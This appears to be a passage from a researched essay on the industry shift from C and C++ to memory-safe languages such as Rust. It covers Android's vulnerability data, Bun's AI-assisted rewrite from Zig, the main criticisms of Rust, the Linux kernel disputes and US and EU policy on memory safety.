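Adopting Rust did not fix the C and C++ code that companies already had. According to Google's Android documentation, over 70 percent of the platform was memory-unsafe code, and rewriting all of it was infeasible. In his 2019 guide for managers, Gaynor advised starting with new projects, then new components of existing projects, and finally an old component, preferably one the team already wanted to rewrite. Mozilla had failed several times to make Firefox's page-styling code run on multiple processor cores in C++, and succeeded only when it rewrote that code in Rust.

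Google (2024) gave a reason to expect this compromise to remove more of the danger than it appears to. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If a company stops adding memory errors, the number in the old code falls even if nobody rewrites it.

Suppose the number halves every 2.5 years. After five years a quarter of the errors remain, and after ten years a sixteenth. Now take a product that contains 400 undiscovered memory errors, whose programmers add about 111 a year while other people find and fix about 111. The number left depends on how much new unsafe code the company writes:

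| Years from now | As much new unsafe code as before | Half as much | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2.5 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| 5 | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| 10 | 400 | 213 | 25 |

The company in the second column fixes more than a thousand errors in ten years but ends with as many as it had at the start. A similar pattern may explain why memory errors stayed near 70 percent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities despite training and testing.

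The halving time is only an illustration. Google estimates that a flaw in Android and Chromium survives 2.5 years on average, which implies a faster decline. If flaws disappear at a constant rate, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5). After five years, about 13.5 percent (e^(−2)) remain, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Using lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, Google got a factor of 3.4, which would leave 29 percent. The quarter assumed in the illustration lies between these two percentages.

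These factors also make rewriting everything a poor way to begin. Replacing five-year-old C eliminates far fewer flaws per hour of work than keeping new C out of the product. Google simulated a code base that doubled in size every six years while its new code moved to safe languages over ten years. In the simulation, memory errors dropped sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

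Old flaws disappear only if someone keeps looking for them, so the strategy still depends on the older practices of testing and patching. It also works less well if programmers keep making large changes to the old code, because those changes introduce new errors.

New code must also work with old code, which had been a problem for users of Ada and CCured. Google built tools that connect Rust with C++ and gave the Rust Foundation, which supports the language, $1 million to work on the same problem.

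### What happened in Android

Android's developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24 percent in 2024. The share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

A share can fall because other flaws multiply, so the counts matter more. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. For 2024 Google projected 36, from 27 by September. Combining the counts with the shares gives rough figures for everything else:

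| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| All vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 70 | about 114 |

Memory errors fell by 84 percent. The number of other flaws rose, which made memory errors' share of all flaws fall a little further. If the number of other flaws had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up about 34 percent of the total in 2024.

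By 2025 Google's own programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after allowing for deletions. Google found that Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Medium and large Rust changes were about a quarter as likely to be rolled back (withdrawn after they had gone in). Vander Stoep called this the biggest surprise, because security had usually meant slower work.

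Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in its five million lines of Rust, an overflow that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The ratio is about 5,000 to one, which Google reported as "more than 1000x".

A rate calculated from one flaw is uncertain, and the Rust code is young, so people have had less time to search it. But even if it had nine more undiscovered flaws, it would still have 500 times fewer per line. If the 200,000 lines in unsafe blocks were as faulty as C, they alone should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that the checks that still apply inside the blocks, the small amount of code around them and the extra attention from reviewers all help, but does not claim to know why the blocks have done so well.

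### Other explanations for the fall

The fall in reported memory errors is unlikely to mean that people stopped looking for vulnerabilities, because the calculated number of other vulnerabilities rose. Researchers could have lost interest in memory errors in particular, but these are among the most valuable vulnerabilities to attackers.

A better objection is that Rust arrived too late to explain the whole decline. Google first reported the fall in 2022, when it was still adding very little Rust to Android compared with C++. The move to memory-safe languages also included Java and Kotlin. Google was also making its remaining C and C++ safer, and thought this work might explain why the results were better than in its simulation. Android is therefore good evidence for writing less new unsafe code, but weaker evidence of how much Rust contributed to the fall.

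The figures on speed need more caution. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, so the difference cannot be explained by Rust attracting better people. But it did not match the tasks by difficulty. A change to a tidy component written last year is probably easier to review than a change to C++ code that twenty people have altered since 2010. Google also thinks its programmers' growing experience with Rust explains much of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024, so a company starting now may not get the same benefit in its first year.

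Monthly patch totals cannot show whether the decline has continued in 2026, because they include every kind of flaw. Google fixed 25 Android flaws in October and more than 200 in November, according to the journalist Ionut Arghire's articles *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*.

### Rust at the companies that wrote the C

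In 2022 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, urged the industry to use Rust for new projects that did not need a garbage collector, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Azure CTO hails 'most loved' Rust*. Microsoft now treats Rust as a "Tier-1" language for its own programmers, alongside C++, C# and TypeScript. Victor Ciura, who works on Microsoft's Rust tools, explained in the Rust Foundation guest post *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that this means a team that picks Rust gets supported tools for every stage from writing code to releasing it. Those tools meet the requirements of the Security Development Lifecycle, the process that grew out of Gates's memo.

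Much of this work is invisible to customers. Microsoft connected the Rust compiler to the part of its C++ compiler that produces machine code for Windows, so that programs in either language work with the same debugging and security tools. More than 100 of Microsoft's project repositories use this setup. But Ciura says that C++ "still dominates" at Microsoft and expects many systems to combine the two languages for years.

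Google now uses Rust beyond Android's system services. Chromium uses Rust code to read PNG images, web fonts and JSON data, which matters because a hostile website can send any of these. Android's version of the Linux kernel has its first Rust driver in use. In April, Google (2026) described bringing Rust to the baseband of its Pixel phones, the modem software that handles incoming radio signals.

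### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, requires programmers to free memory themselves. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described how Anthropic's Claude models translated it into Rust.

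Bun's developers kept fixing use-after-frees and double frees. One bug was the list problem described above. A user's code could make Bun reorganise a table of connections while another part of Bun still held addresses into it. The developers already tested every change with AddressSanitizer and fuzzed Bun around the clock. They considered a strict style guide for handling memory, but code reviewers would have had to enforce it. Sumner preferred Rust because "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide".

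Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it, and said Bun would never have given up a year of other work. With Claude it took eleven days in May 2026, and about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig's patterns into Rust. Claude then went through every field of every data structure and proposed how long its memory had to last.
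2. After a trial with three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for mistakes.
3. None of the result compiled at first. Claude worked through about 1,600 compiler errors in some 12 hours, by the account in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.
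4. Claude fixed failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on every platform. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new version, and Sumner checked that none had been skipped.

The reviewers caught errors that the compiler had accepted. In one, the Rust code passed memory to a C library and freed it immediately, before the library had finished with it. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with an address, and Bun still relies on several large C and C++ libraries. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks.

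The translation introduced 19 known regressions, which the team fixed. In one, a wrong limit in the new code exposed an old mistake that put an item one place past the end of a list. Rust's bounds check crashed the program before it could write there. Bun's Zig versions for Mac and Linux had left out bounds checks for speed, an option that Hoare's customers refused.

Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the translated Bun since June. The software developer Simon Willison noted in July that the tool started 10 percent faster on Linux, but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" (Willison, 2026).

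Outsiders were less impressed by the delay that followed. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in late July that the rewrite still had no public release and that few open-source projects could spend $15,000 a day. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen listed missed release dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Bun released the Rust version on 20 August (Bun, 2026).

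Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blamed Bun's programmers in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), calling code quality the main problem. Sumner agreed that Zig was not at fault, since other projects use it without Bun's bugs. He said that few programs mix garbage-collected and manually managed memory as Bun does. Kelley may be right that a more careful team would have made fewer errors, but Bun already had code and users, and its developers had to choose something that would work for them.

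Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that were reproducible in the old one. It is unclear how many of those fixes came from Rust, because the team also improved its search for memory leaks and ran 11 rounds of AI security review.

### What AI changes

Bun's translation cost about 31 cents a line. At that price, translating the ten million lines that the manager in the previous section gave up on rewriting would cost about $3.1 million. That figure excludes staff and test machines, and it applies only to programs with tests as thorough as Bun's, which include over a million individual checks. Many old C programs lack such tests, so nobody could tell whether a translation still did the same thing.

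A smaller project was more cautious. Willison quoted the developer who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to move part of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser, to Rust. The developer chose what to translate and in what order, gave the agents hundreds of short instructions, and required the output to match the old version's byte for byte. The work took two weeks instead of several months and produced about 25,000 lines.

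Microsoft is studying translation on a much larger scale. In December 2025 its engineer Galen Hunt advertised a job with the goal to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030", ITPro reported. After a public reaction, Hunt said the work was a research project and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust, according to Techzine's *Microsoft engineer says Windows isn't being rewritten to Rust with AI*.

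Cheaper translation could also give companies a financial reason to switch to memory-safe code. In the earlier example, a memory-safe version cost the company $2 million extra but saved it only $500,000, because its customers bore most of the damage. If AI cut the extra cost below $500,000, the company would choose the safe version without any change in the law or in what customers know.

AI also speeds up the search for bugs. Bun's fuzzers have run its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times since the translation. They pass each failure to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review, and this has produced around 15 fixes. If such tools made the number of old flaws halve every year instead of every 2.5 years, 1/32 of them would remain after five years instead of 1/4. But attackers can use similar tools, so a company that is slow to install fixes may be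 in more danger from its old C code than before.

The third change concerns new code. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's lead designers, argues in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026) that Rust suits AI agents because its compiler rejects many of their mistakes. He reports that an agent's program often passes the first few tests and then fails in a bizarre way because the agent misunderstood the task. The compiler applies its rules to every line, including code for cases no one thought to test. Agents may also make Rust's learning curve less of a problem, since they can work through hundreds of compiler errors that would discourage a beginner.

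Matsakis admits that he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and he also describes its limits. A compiler can rule out certain bugs but cannot check whether a program does what its user wanted. One of Bun's regressions was of this kind. A necessary step was inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the step never ran. Both versions were memory-safe at that point, but only the original worked. In *RIIIR*, a conference talk in June, Matsakis had also said that agents don't make the best use of Rust's idioms, its customary ways of writing things. Code that compiles may therefore still be hard for people to maintain.

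### What sped the change

The best evidence of motive is what the developers reported. Google attributes Android's decision to the rising cost and complexity of dealing with memory errors, and Sumner said he was tired of worrying about crashes. Both were spending staff time on their own bugs. The maker of a small program that customers buy once has less reason to act, so these cases do not refute the argument that vendors escape most of the cost of their bugs.

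Rust was probably necessary for the systems software that Java could not replace. But its release was not enough. Version 1.0 came out in 2015, and Android's programmers did not add as much Rust as C++ until about 2024. Much of that time was spent training people and connecting Rust to existing code and tools. Google and Microsoft could pay for this work, which the university researchers who built CCured and Cyclone could not have done alone.

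Google published its explanation of how old flaws disappear in 2024, five years into the change, though it had noticed by 2021 that Android's memory errors were concentrated in recent code. The explanation may be more useful to companies that have yet to start than it was to Google, because it shows managers that the benefits come long before all the C code is gone.

AI has had the least time to make a difference. Android's memory errors had already fallen by more than four-fifths before programmers used agents widely. Matsakis quotes David Tolnay, a well-known Rust developer, as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. But TypeScript grew even faster there, so part of the increase reflects agents producing more code of every kind.

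## What do critics of memory-safe languages say?

Critics of Rust often start with flaws other than memory errors. For example, a program that stays within its own memory can still delete the wrong files. In Android, these other flaws became more numerous as memory errors fell.

Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, is the clearest example. In October 2025 its maker, Canonical, replaced the GNU coreutils, which are C programs for basic jobs such as copying and deleting files, with uutils, a rewrite in Rust. Canonical paid the security firm Zellic to examine the new commands. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds. Seven of the 73 issues in the first round were critical, according to *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026).

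Forty-four of the issues received entries in the CVE catalogue. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) lists them all, and none is a memory error. The command `rm`, for instance, rightly refused to delete the current folder when a user called it `.`, but accepted `./`, which means the same thing. It then deleted everything inside while printing "Invalid input". A user who typed `kill -1` and forgot to name a program could shut down every program they could see.

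About a dozen of the 44 involve timing. The command `install` puts a new file in place in two steps:

1. It deletes any old file at the destination.
2. It creates a new file with the same name and copies the data into it.

Between the steps, an attacker who can write to that folder can create a link with the same name and point it to the system's password file. If an administrator is running the command, the second step follows the link and overwrites the passwords. Rust's compiler doesn't catch this because it controls what can change a value in the program's memory, while other programs can change the disk at any time. The developers fixed the flaw by using a request that fails if anything already has that name.

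corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out that such mistakes are in some ways easier to avoid in C. C programmers tend to open a file once and keep working with the open file, while Rust's most convenient functions look up the name again each time. So Rust's library repeated a fault of `strcpy`, in that the easiest function to use was a dangerous one.

Flaws like these are also hard to find automatically. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, AddressSanitizer can detect that a program has accessed memory it shouldn't, but not that it should have rejected `./`.

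In reply, corrode lists nine memory bugs that the GNU developers fixed between 2021 and 2026, including an overflow in the command that prints the current folder's name. It also claims that the Rust version shipped no such bugs over a comparable period, but a reader called this untrue and linked to a security advisory. The comparison is also loose, because it compares a paid audit of one program with the release notes of another.

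A better criticism is that these were the wrong programs to rewrite. A reader commenting on LWN's *Rewriting the GNU Coreutils in Rust* (2021) accepted that the C commands probably still had memory errors but doubted that these were the most pressing problem. Google's finding that old code has the fewest undiscovered flaws supports that doubt. The GNU commands are about 40 years old, and a rewrite discards decades of small corrections along with the remaining memory errors. Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its April 2026 release because of the timing flaws, though it planned to replace them by October. This criticism doesn't apply to writing new programs in Rust, which is what Google recommended.

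### Making C++ safe enough

Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, objected in 2023 to the National Security Agency's advice to move away from C and C++. He complained that the agency treated the two as one language, ignored thirty years of improvements to C++, and considered only one kind of safety. Stroustrup wants compilers to offer "profiles", sets of rules that a team can switch on. A bounds profile might forbid calculations with raw addresses and check every array access. The code would remain C++, and a team could adopt one profile at a time.

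Herb Sutter, who led the C++ standards committee for many years, takes a similar view. In *Podcast interview*, he says the immediate problem is that it is "too easy by default" to write vulnerabilities that stricter enforcement of known rules would have caught. These rules cover types, bounds, initialisation and lifetimes. Sutter concedes a good deal to Rust's supporters by accepting that the tool should prevent such vulnerabilities, and the disagreement is about whether C++ can do so.

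Lifetimes are the hardest part. Suppose a function takes the addresses of Ann's and Boris's records and returns the address of whichever customer has spent more. If the program then frees Ann's record, the returned address may no longer be valid. A C++ compiler that checks only the function's declaration cannot determine that the result might point to Ann's record. Rust makes the programmer declare that the result may point to either record.

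In 2024 the compiler developer Sean Baxter proposed Safe C++, which would add such declarations and a borrow checker to the language. Baxter had a working compiler, but to benefit from it programmers would have had to write new declarations and use a new standard library, which is much of the work of moving to Rust. In November 2024 more committee members preferred profiles, and Baxter later dropped the proposal. Profiles were not ready in time for the C++26 standard either.

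The committee did add a hardened standard library to C++26, in which common operations check bounds. Google had already turned on similar checks across its server software, and reported in 2024 that they slowed it by about 0.3 percent on average and exposed more than 1,000 bugs. With so small a slowdown, it is hard to defend leaving the checks out. But they protect only code that uses the library's own containers, so the greeting program, which uses a plain array and `strcpy`, would still overflow. Bounds checks also don't stop use-after-frees.

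### Catching every error at run time

Fil-C, a compiler by the programmer Filip Pizlo, goes further. It gives each pointer a record of the memory it may access, much as CCured did, but keeps the record where the program can't read or alter it, so pointers keep their usual size and most C code needs few changes.

Writing the ninth letter of "Maximilian" would go past the recorded limits, so the program would stop. When a program frees Ann's record, Fil-C marks that memory as unusable, and a garbage collector recycles it only once no pointer to it remains. If the program later used the old address of Ann's record, it would stop instead of reading Boris's data. Fil-C has no equivalent of Rust's `unsafe` blocks, so programmers can't switch the checks off for a few lines.

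*Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes the drawbacks of Fil-C. Some programs run several times slower, and all of them need its garbage collector. They also cannot use libraries built with an ordinary compiler, so somebody has to rebuild those too. Many everyday programs could run acceptably despite these drawbacks, and Sarnacki argues that Rust is often a good fit for the others. The bugs also remain in the code, so an attacker who could once take over a program may still be able to crash it.

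Other tools each prevent some kinds of memory error, and a company might hope to combine them. Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026), in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, tested that idea in August. One of the tools was Checked C, a Microsoft extension of C in which programmers declare the limits of each buffer. Two others, MarkUs and FFMalloc, replace the allocator, the code that hands out memory. FFMalloc never uses the same address twice, so Boris's record could never appear at Ann's old address. The researchers compared what the tools claim to prevent with the number of flaws of each kind in a public database:

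| Kind of error | Recorded flaws | Tool that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 5,121 | new allocator |
| Use of an empty ("null") pointer | 3,723 | Checked C |
| Buffer overflow | 2,795 | Checked C |
| Double free | 574 | new allocator |
| Reading past a buffer | 74 | Checked C |
| Use of an uninitialised variable | 19 | neither, fully |

Checked C and a new allocator together cover the kinds of error behind 12,287 of the 12,306 flaws, or 99.8 percent. The other 19 flaws are a weak reason to change languages, although the researchers present the kind of error that isn't covered as a fundamental gap.

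Their practical results are a better reason. Checked C crashed immediately when the researchers combined it with a version of AddressSanitizer that uses special hardware. After a tool automatically added Checked C's declarations to 33 test programs, 14 would not compile. The protected C programs took between 1.5 and 4.5 times as long as the Rust ones, and Rust was faster in seven of nine tasks. These were small test programs on one laptop, and the researchers did not test Fil-C. Still, anyone who wants safe C now may have to accept a slower program than they would get in Rust.

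### The people Rust still has to trust

Pizlo and Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, call Rust unsafe because programmers can bypass some of its guarantees. Kelley has proposed a Zig mode, inspired by Fil-C, that would be "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)".

The critics are right that bypassing Rust's safety checks causes errors. In 2021 Yechan Bae and colleagues at Georgia Tech scanned 43,000 Rust packages with a tool called Rudra and found 264 previously unknown memory errors, two of them in the standard library. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) reports 46 cases of undefined behavior in 37 libraries that call code in other languages. Other researchers examined the causes of 64 memory errors in unsafe Rust and found that in every case the programmer had broken a rule stated in the unsafe function's documentation. Van Oorschot's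 remark that words in documents do not stop errors applies to Rust as well.

However, counts of such errors make Rust look worse than it is. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing them with counts for C, because programmers treat potential memory vulnerabilities differently in the two languages. If misusing a function that Rust classes as safe can cause a memory error, Rust programmers consider the function faulty, even if nobody has ever misused it. C programmers would blame the caller. By Rust's standard, `strcpy` itself would be a vulnerability. Rust therefore differs from C in its norm of responsibility as well as its compiler, and its programmers report many errors that C programmers would not count.

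Even Rust's own experts sometimes fail to meet this standard. Bae now works at Microsoft's FORGE Lab, which used an AI system to search Rust's standard library. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reported in November that the lab had found several memory errors, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. The unsafe code behind them had trusted something it should not have, in one of three ways:

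- **It trusted other code not to fail partway.** Suppose a function moves a record out of a list, calls the user's code, and then puts the record back. If the user's code stops with an error, the record may now have two owners, and the program may free it twice.
- **It trusted code supplied by the user.** A collection might report that it holds ten items and then deliver twelve. If the library reserves room for ten and doesn't check, the last two overflow, much as OpenSSL took the attacker's word for a length in Heartbleed.
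- **It trusted the underlying system.** A library might ask the operating system to fill a buffer and believe whatever number of bytes the system reports.

The compiler can be wrong too. Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and the model found dozens of counterexamples, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*. One was a five-line program in safe Rust that reads freed memory because of a bug that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. The developers already knew of other flaws of this kind. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* explains that they remain unfixed because simple fixes would also break safe programs that people have written. The C committee was also reluctant to break existing programs.

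So "memory-safe" is not literally true of Rust, and anyone who needs a guarantee without exceptions has a reason to prefer something like Fil-C. Most people need to know how often the exceptions matter, and Android's record with Rust suggests that they rarely do. The trusted code is also small enough to examine closely. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project, begun in November 2024, to prove mathematically that the library never causes undefined behaviour. About 7,500 of the library's 34,000 functions are unsafe, so this is a lot of work, but a proof about one function protects every program that uses it.

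### Does control bring understanding?

Some C programmers think the language makes people more careful. Steenberg Hald (2025), in *Why is C the safest language?*, notes that OpenSSL, most operating system kernels and much of the world's other trusted software are written in C. Steenberg Hald, who represents Sweden on the C standards committee, offers 13 theories to explain this. One is that C programmers have to do most things themselves, so they understand their software more completely and can spot its weaknesses. Another is that managing memory becomes second nature to them, as dealing with traffic does to people who live in a city.

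The essay presents these as ideas for research and does not claim to have quantitative evidence. The list of successful programs is weak support, because no safe language offered C's speed and control when most of them began. Steenberg Hald replies that Java is now old enough to have displaced C if it were much better. But Java's garbage collection kept it out of much systems software, regardless of its safety.

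Familiarity with C does not reliably prevent memory errors, even among the people who know it best. Microsoft was still patching hundreds a year in 2019, and even Miller, who worked on the company's defences, introduced one. People who live in cities get used to traffic, but drivers still hit some of them, which is why cities build pavements and crossings.

The Rust Foundation's *Does Using Rust Really Make Our Software Safer?* describes a small experiment that compares the languages more directly. Four engineers each wrote a Rust version of part of Nucleus NET, a networking product written in C. The code had to decode messages from the network, including malformed ones. Of 18 tests, the C original passed six, failed five in ordinary ways, and failed seven in ways that an attacker might exploit. The Rust versions passed between 12 and 17 tests and had no dangerous failures. But the four engineers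 had fuzzed their code, and nobody wrote a new C version under the same conditions, so some of the difference may be due to the fuzzing.

The theory about control does fit one case. Rust's convenient file functions hid the repeated lookups that made `install` dangerous, and a C programmer working with an open file would have been less likely to make that mistake. Control seems to help more when a convenient function hides something important than when a programmer has to get thousands of lengths right.

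### Two duties in the Linux kernel

Linux accepted Rust as an experiment in 2022, mainly for drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate devices. The argument that followed was more about who would do the extra work than about whether Rust prevents memory errors.

Kernel developers have a long-standing rule that whoever changes an internal function must also fix all the code that uses it. If a developer adds an argument to a C function that 50 drivers call, that developer must update all 50. If five of them are written in Rust, the developer has to learn Rust, wait for someone else to fix them, or leave them broken. A maintainer who refuses Rust for this reason can see the refusal as looking after the kernel.

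Rust's supporters wanted the rules for using the kernel's functions, such as which part of the kernel must free a piece of memory, to be written in a form that a compiler could check. For many C functions, those rules existed only in the code and in the maintainers' heads. At a conference in May 2024, Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the leaders of the Rust work, proposed writing down such rules for file systems. Ted Ts'o, a senior file system developer, objected that C developers would keep changing their code and said he would not fix the Rust code that broke as a result. Almeida Filho left the project that August and blamed "nontechnical nonsense".

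The next dispute involved Christoph Hellwig, who had cared enough about overflows to offer `strlcpy`, a safer C function, to glibc in 2000. By January 2025 he maintained the kernel code that lets devices read and write memory directly, and he refused to accept Rust code that called it. The Rust code was in a separate folder, and its developers had promised to maintain it, but Hellwig thought a kernel written in two languages would become impossible to maintain.

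Hector Martin, who led the effort to run Linux on Apple's computers, attacked the refusal on social media. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, rebuked Martin for it, and Martin resigned as a kernel maintainer in February 2025. Later that month Torvalds also ruled against Hellwig. He wrote that maintainers did not have to read Rust or accept it in their own code, but they could not decide who used that code. The people who had chosen Rust therefore remained responsible for fixing Rust code.

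In December 2025 the Linux kernel's leading maintainers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. That month the kernel's Rust code received its first CVE entry, which Weekly Rust's *Rust's First Linux CVE* covered. The flaw was in an unsafe block that removed an item from a list while another part of the driver could be changing the same list. The kernel's C code received 159 entries on the same day, but almost all of the kernel is in C, so the two counts are weak evidence of which language is safer.

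### Blame for choosing the wrong language

People used to call programmers incompetent for writing overflows, and some now call them irresponsible for still using C. Steenberg Hald complains that security researchers dismiss experienced C developers as not knowing what they are doing, and the Rust Foundation's article warns its readers against mocking these developers. Rust programmers face a similar charge. Sarnacki often sees people claim that anyone who really cared about memory safety would give up Rust for Fil-C.

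Blaming the choice of language has some merit, because choosing a memory-safe language, like avoiding `gets`, takes only one decision. A company that starts writing a program in C in 2026 to handle untrusted files, with no special reason to use C, has made an avoidable mistake. But the programmers who will write the code often don't choose the language. A maintainer who inherited thirty years of C didn't choose it either, and blaming that person doesn't pay for translating the code.

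People can still be tempted to blame the programmer after a switch to a memory-safe language. The developers of `install` used the most convenient function in the library, as the author of `greet` had, but it would be easy to call them careless because Rust's documentation describes the safer request. Rust's developers could help the next team more by making the safer request the easiest one to use.

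## How did governments shift responsibility to software makers?

Most government guidance on memory safety is advice that companies can ignore without penalty, though news reports often call it a mandate or a deadline. For a time, US agencies could buy software only from makers that signed a statement about how they developed it, but the government dropped that condition in January 2026. The European Union has passed two binding laws, neither of which requires a particular programming language.

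| Measure | Force | What it asks of makers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance (US, 2022) | advice | move to memory-safe languages where possible |
| National Cybersecurity Strategy (US, 2023) | proposal for a law | pay for harm caused by careless development |
| Roadmap guide (US and allies, December 2023) | advice | publish a plan for removing memory-unsafe code |
| White House report (US, February 2024) | advice | adopt memory-safe languages |
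| Secure by Design pledge (US, from May 2024) | public promise | make progress on seven security goals |
| "Bad practices" guidance (US, October 2024) | advice | use safe languages for new products and publish plans for old ones |
| CISA and NSA guide (US, June 2025) | advice | adopt memory-safe languages |
| Attestation form (US, 2022 to January 2026) | purchasing condition | sign a statement about development practices |
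| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, in stages from 2026) | legal duty | build secure products, fix flaws and report attacks |
| Product Liability Directive (EU, from December 2026) | liability | compensate people harmed by defective software |

### Why the makers should bear the burden

The White House wrote in its 2023 strategy that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks" and that one person's click on a suspicious link should not affect national security. It wanted to ask more of "the most capable and best-positioned actors", including the companies that build and run important systems.

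Kemba Walden, then the acting national cyber director, gave school districts as an example. Walden said that expecting them to face international criminal groups largely alone "isn't just unfair, it's ineffective", Government Technology reported. A school has limited ability to prevent attacks because it can install a fix but can't repair an overflow in a program whose source code it has never seen.

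Companies asked who would pay for secure design. Jack Cable, a senior technical advisor at CISA, said at an event held by ISC2, an association of security professionals, that customers were already paying through ransoms, data breaches and extra security products. Cable accepted that secure design isn't cheap, but expected it to cost less in the long run. The company in the earlier example likewise left its customers to bear most of the damage.

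Officials liked to compare the policy to car safety. CISA and its partners used seat belts to explain security by default, and Sidley's *Biden Administration Announces National Cybersecurity Strategy* notes that other members of the administration made the same comparison. It suits the argument because road-safety campaigns had long focused on drivers. But seat belts became universal in new American cars through regulation, not encouragement. Congress authorised federal vehicle safety standards in 1966, and those standards have required seat belts in new cars since 1968. CISA had no power to set similar requirements for software.

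The strategy proposed a law that would stop software makers with market power from using contracts to escape all liability. Companies that developed software securely would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits. The volunteer author of an open-source component would not be liable when a company built that component into a product.

The law's effect would have depended largely on what counted as secure development. Suppose an attacker exploits a use-after-free in an accounting program written in C. If the safe harbour covers companies that test their C code thoroughly, the customers get nothing and the maker has little reason to change languages. If it requires a memory-safe language for new code, the maker has a strong reason to switch. The White House named a general framework of good practices as a starting point and left the details for later. Congress never passed the law,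 and the strategy that replaced this one in March 2026 moved away from the idea.

### Advice with a date attached

The NSA published its first guidance on memory safety in November 2022. Besides Rust, it has approved languages including Python, Java, Go, Ada and Delphi, according to TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*. In *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, Lord explained that CISA prefers memory-safe languages to mitigations because mitigations need constant upkeep, while code in a memory-safe language stays memory-safe without further work. This is true of most such code, but slightly overstated for code with unsafe blocks.

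In December 2023, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom asked software makers to publish "memory safe roadmaps". The NSA listed what a roadmap should contain, including dated phases, a date for using memory-safe languages in new systems, and plans for training and for components from other suppliers. The agencies addressed CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) to executives as well as engineers. That was sensible, since programmers often don't choose the language or set the budget. A published plan also gives customers something to compare when every company calls its product secure.

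The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) followed in February 2024 with a report, *Back to the Building Blocks*. In its summary, ONCD (2024) described the choice of programming language as the most powerful way for software makers to reduce memory errors, but acknowledged that a memory-safe language may not be feasible in some situations. It also asked researchers for better ways to measure software security. An official told reporters that moving to memory-safe code could become a "multi-decade effort", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Calls on Software Devs to go ‘Memory Safe’*.

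The strongest wording came that October, in CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), which covered products for critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The agencies wrote that starting a new line of these products in C or C++, when a safe alternative was readily available, "is dangerous and significantly elevates risk to national security". They asked makers of existing products to publish a memory safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, unless support would end before 2030. But they also wrote that the guidance "imposes no requirement".

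The 2026 deadline applied only to publishing a plan, although TechRepublic's headline suggests that companies were to stop using C and C++ by then. A company that published its plan on time could keep most of its C for years, provided it worked on the riskiest parts first.

CISA and the FBI received 78 public comments on *Product Security Bad Practices* and issued a revised version in January 2025. The revision acknowledged that moving to memory-safe languages takes significant time and money. A company might use a safe language for new components first, protect old code with mitigations, and later rewrite high-risk parts such as encryption code.

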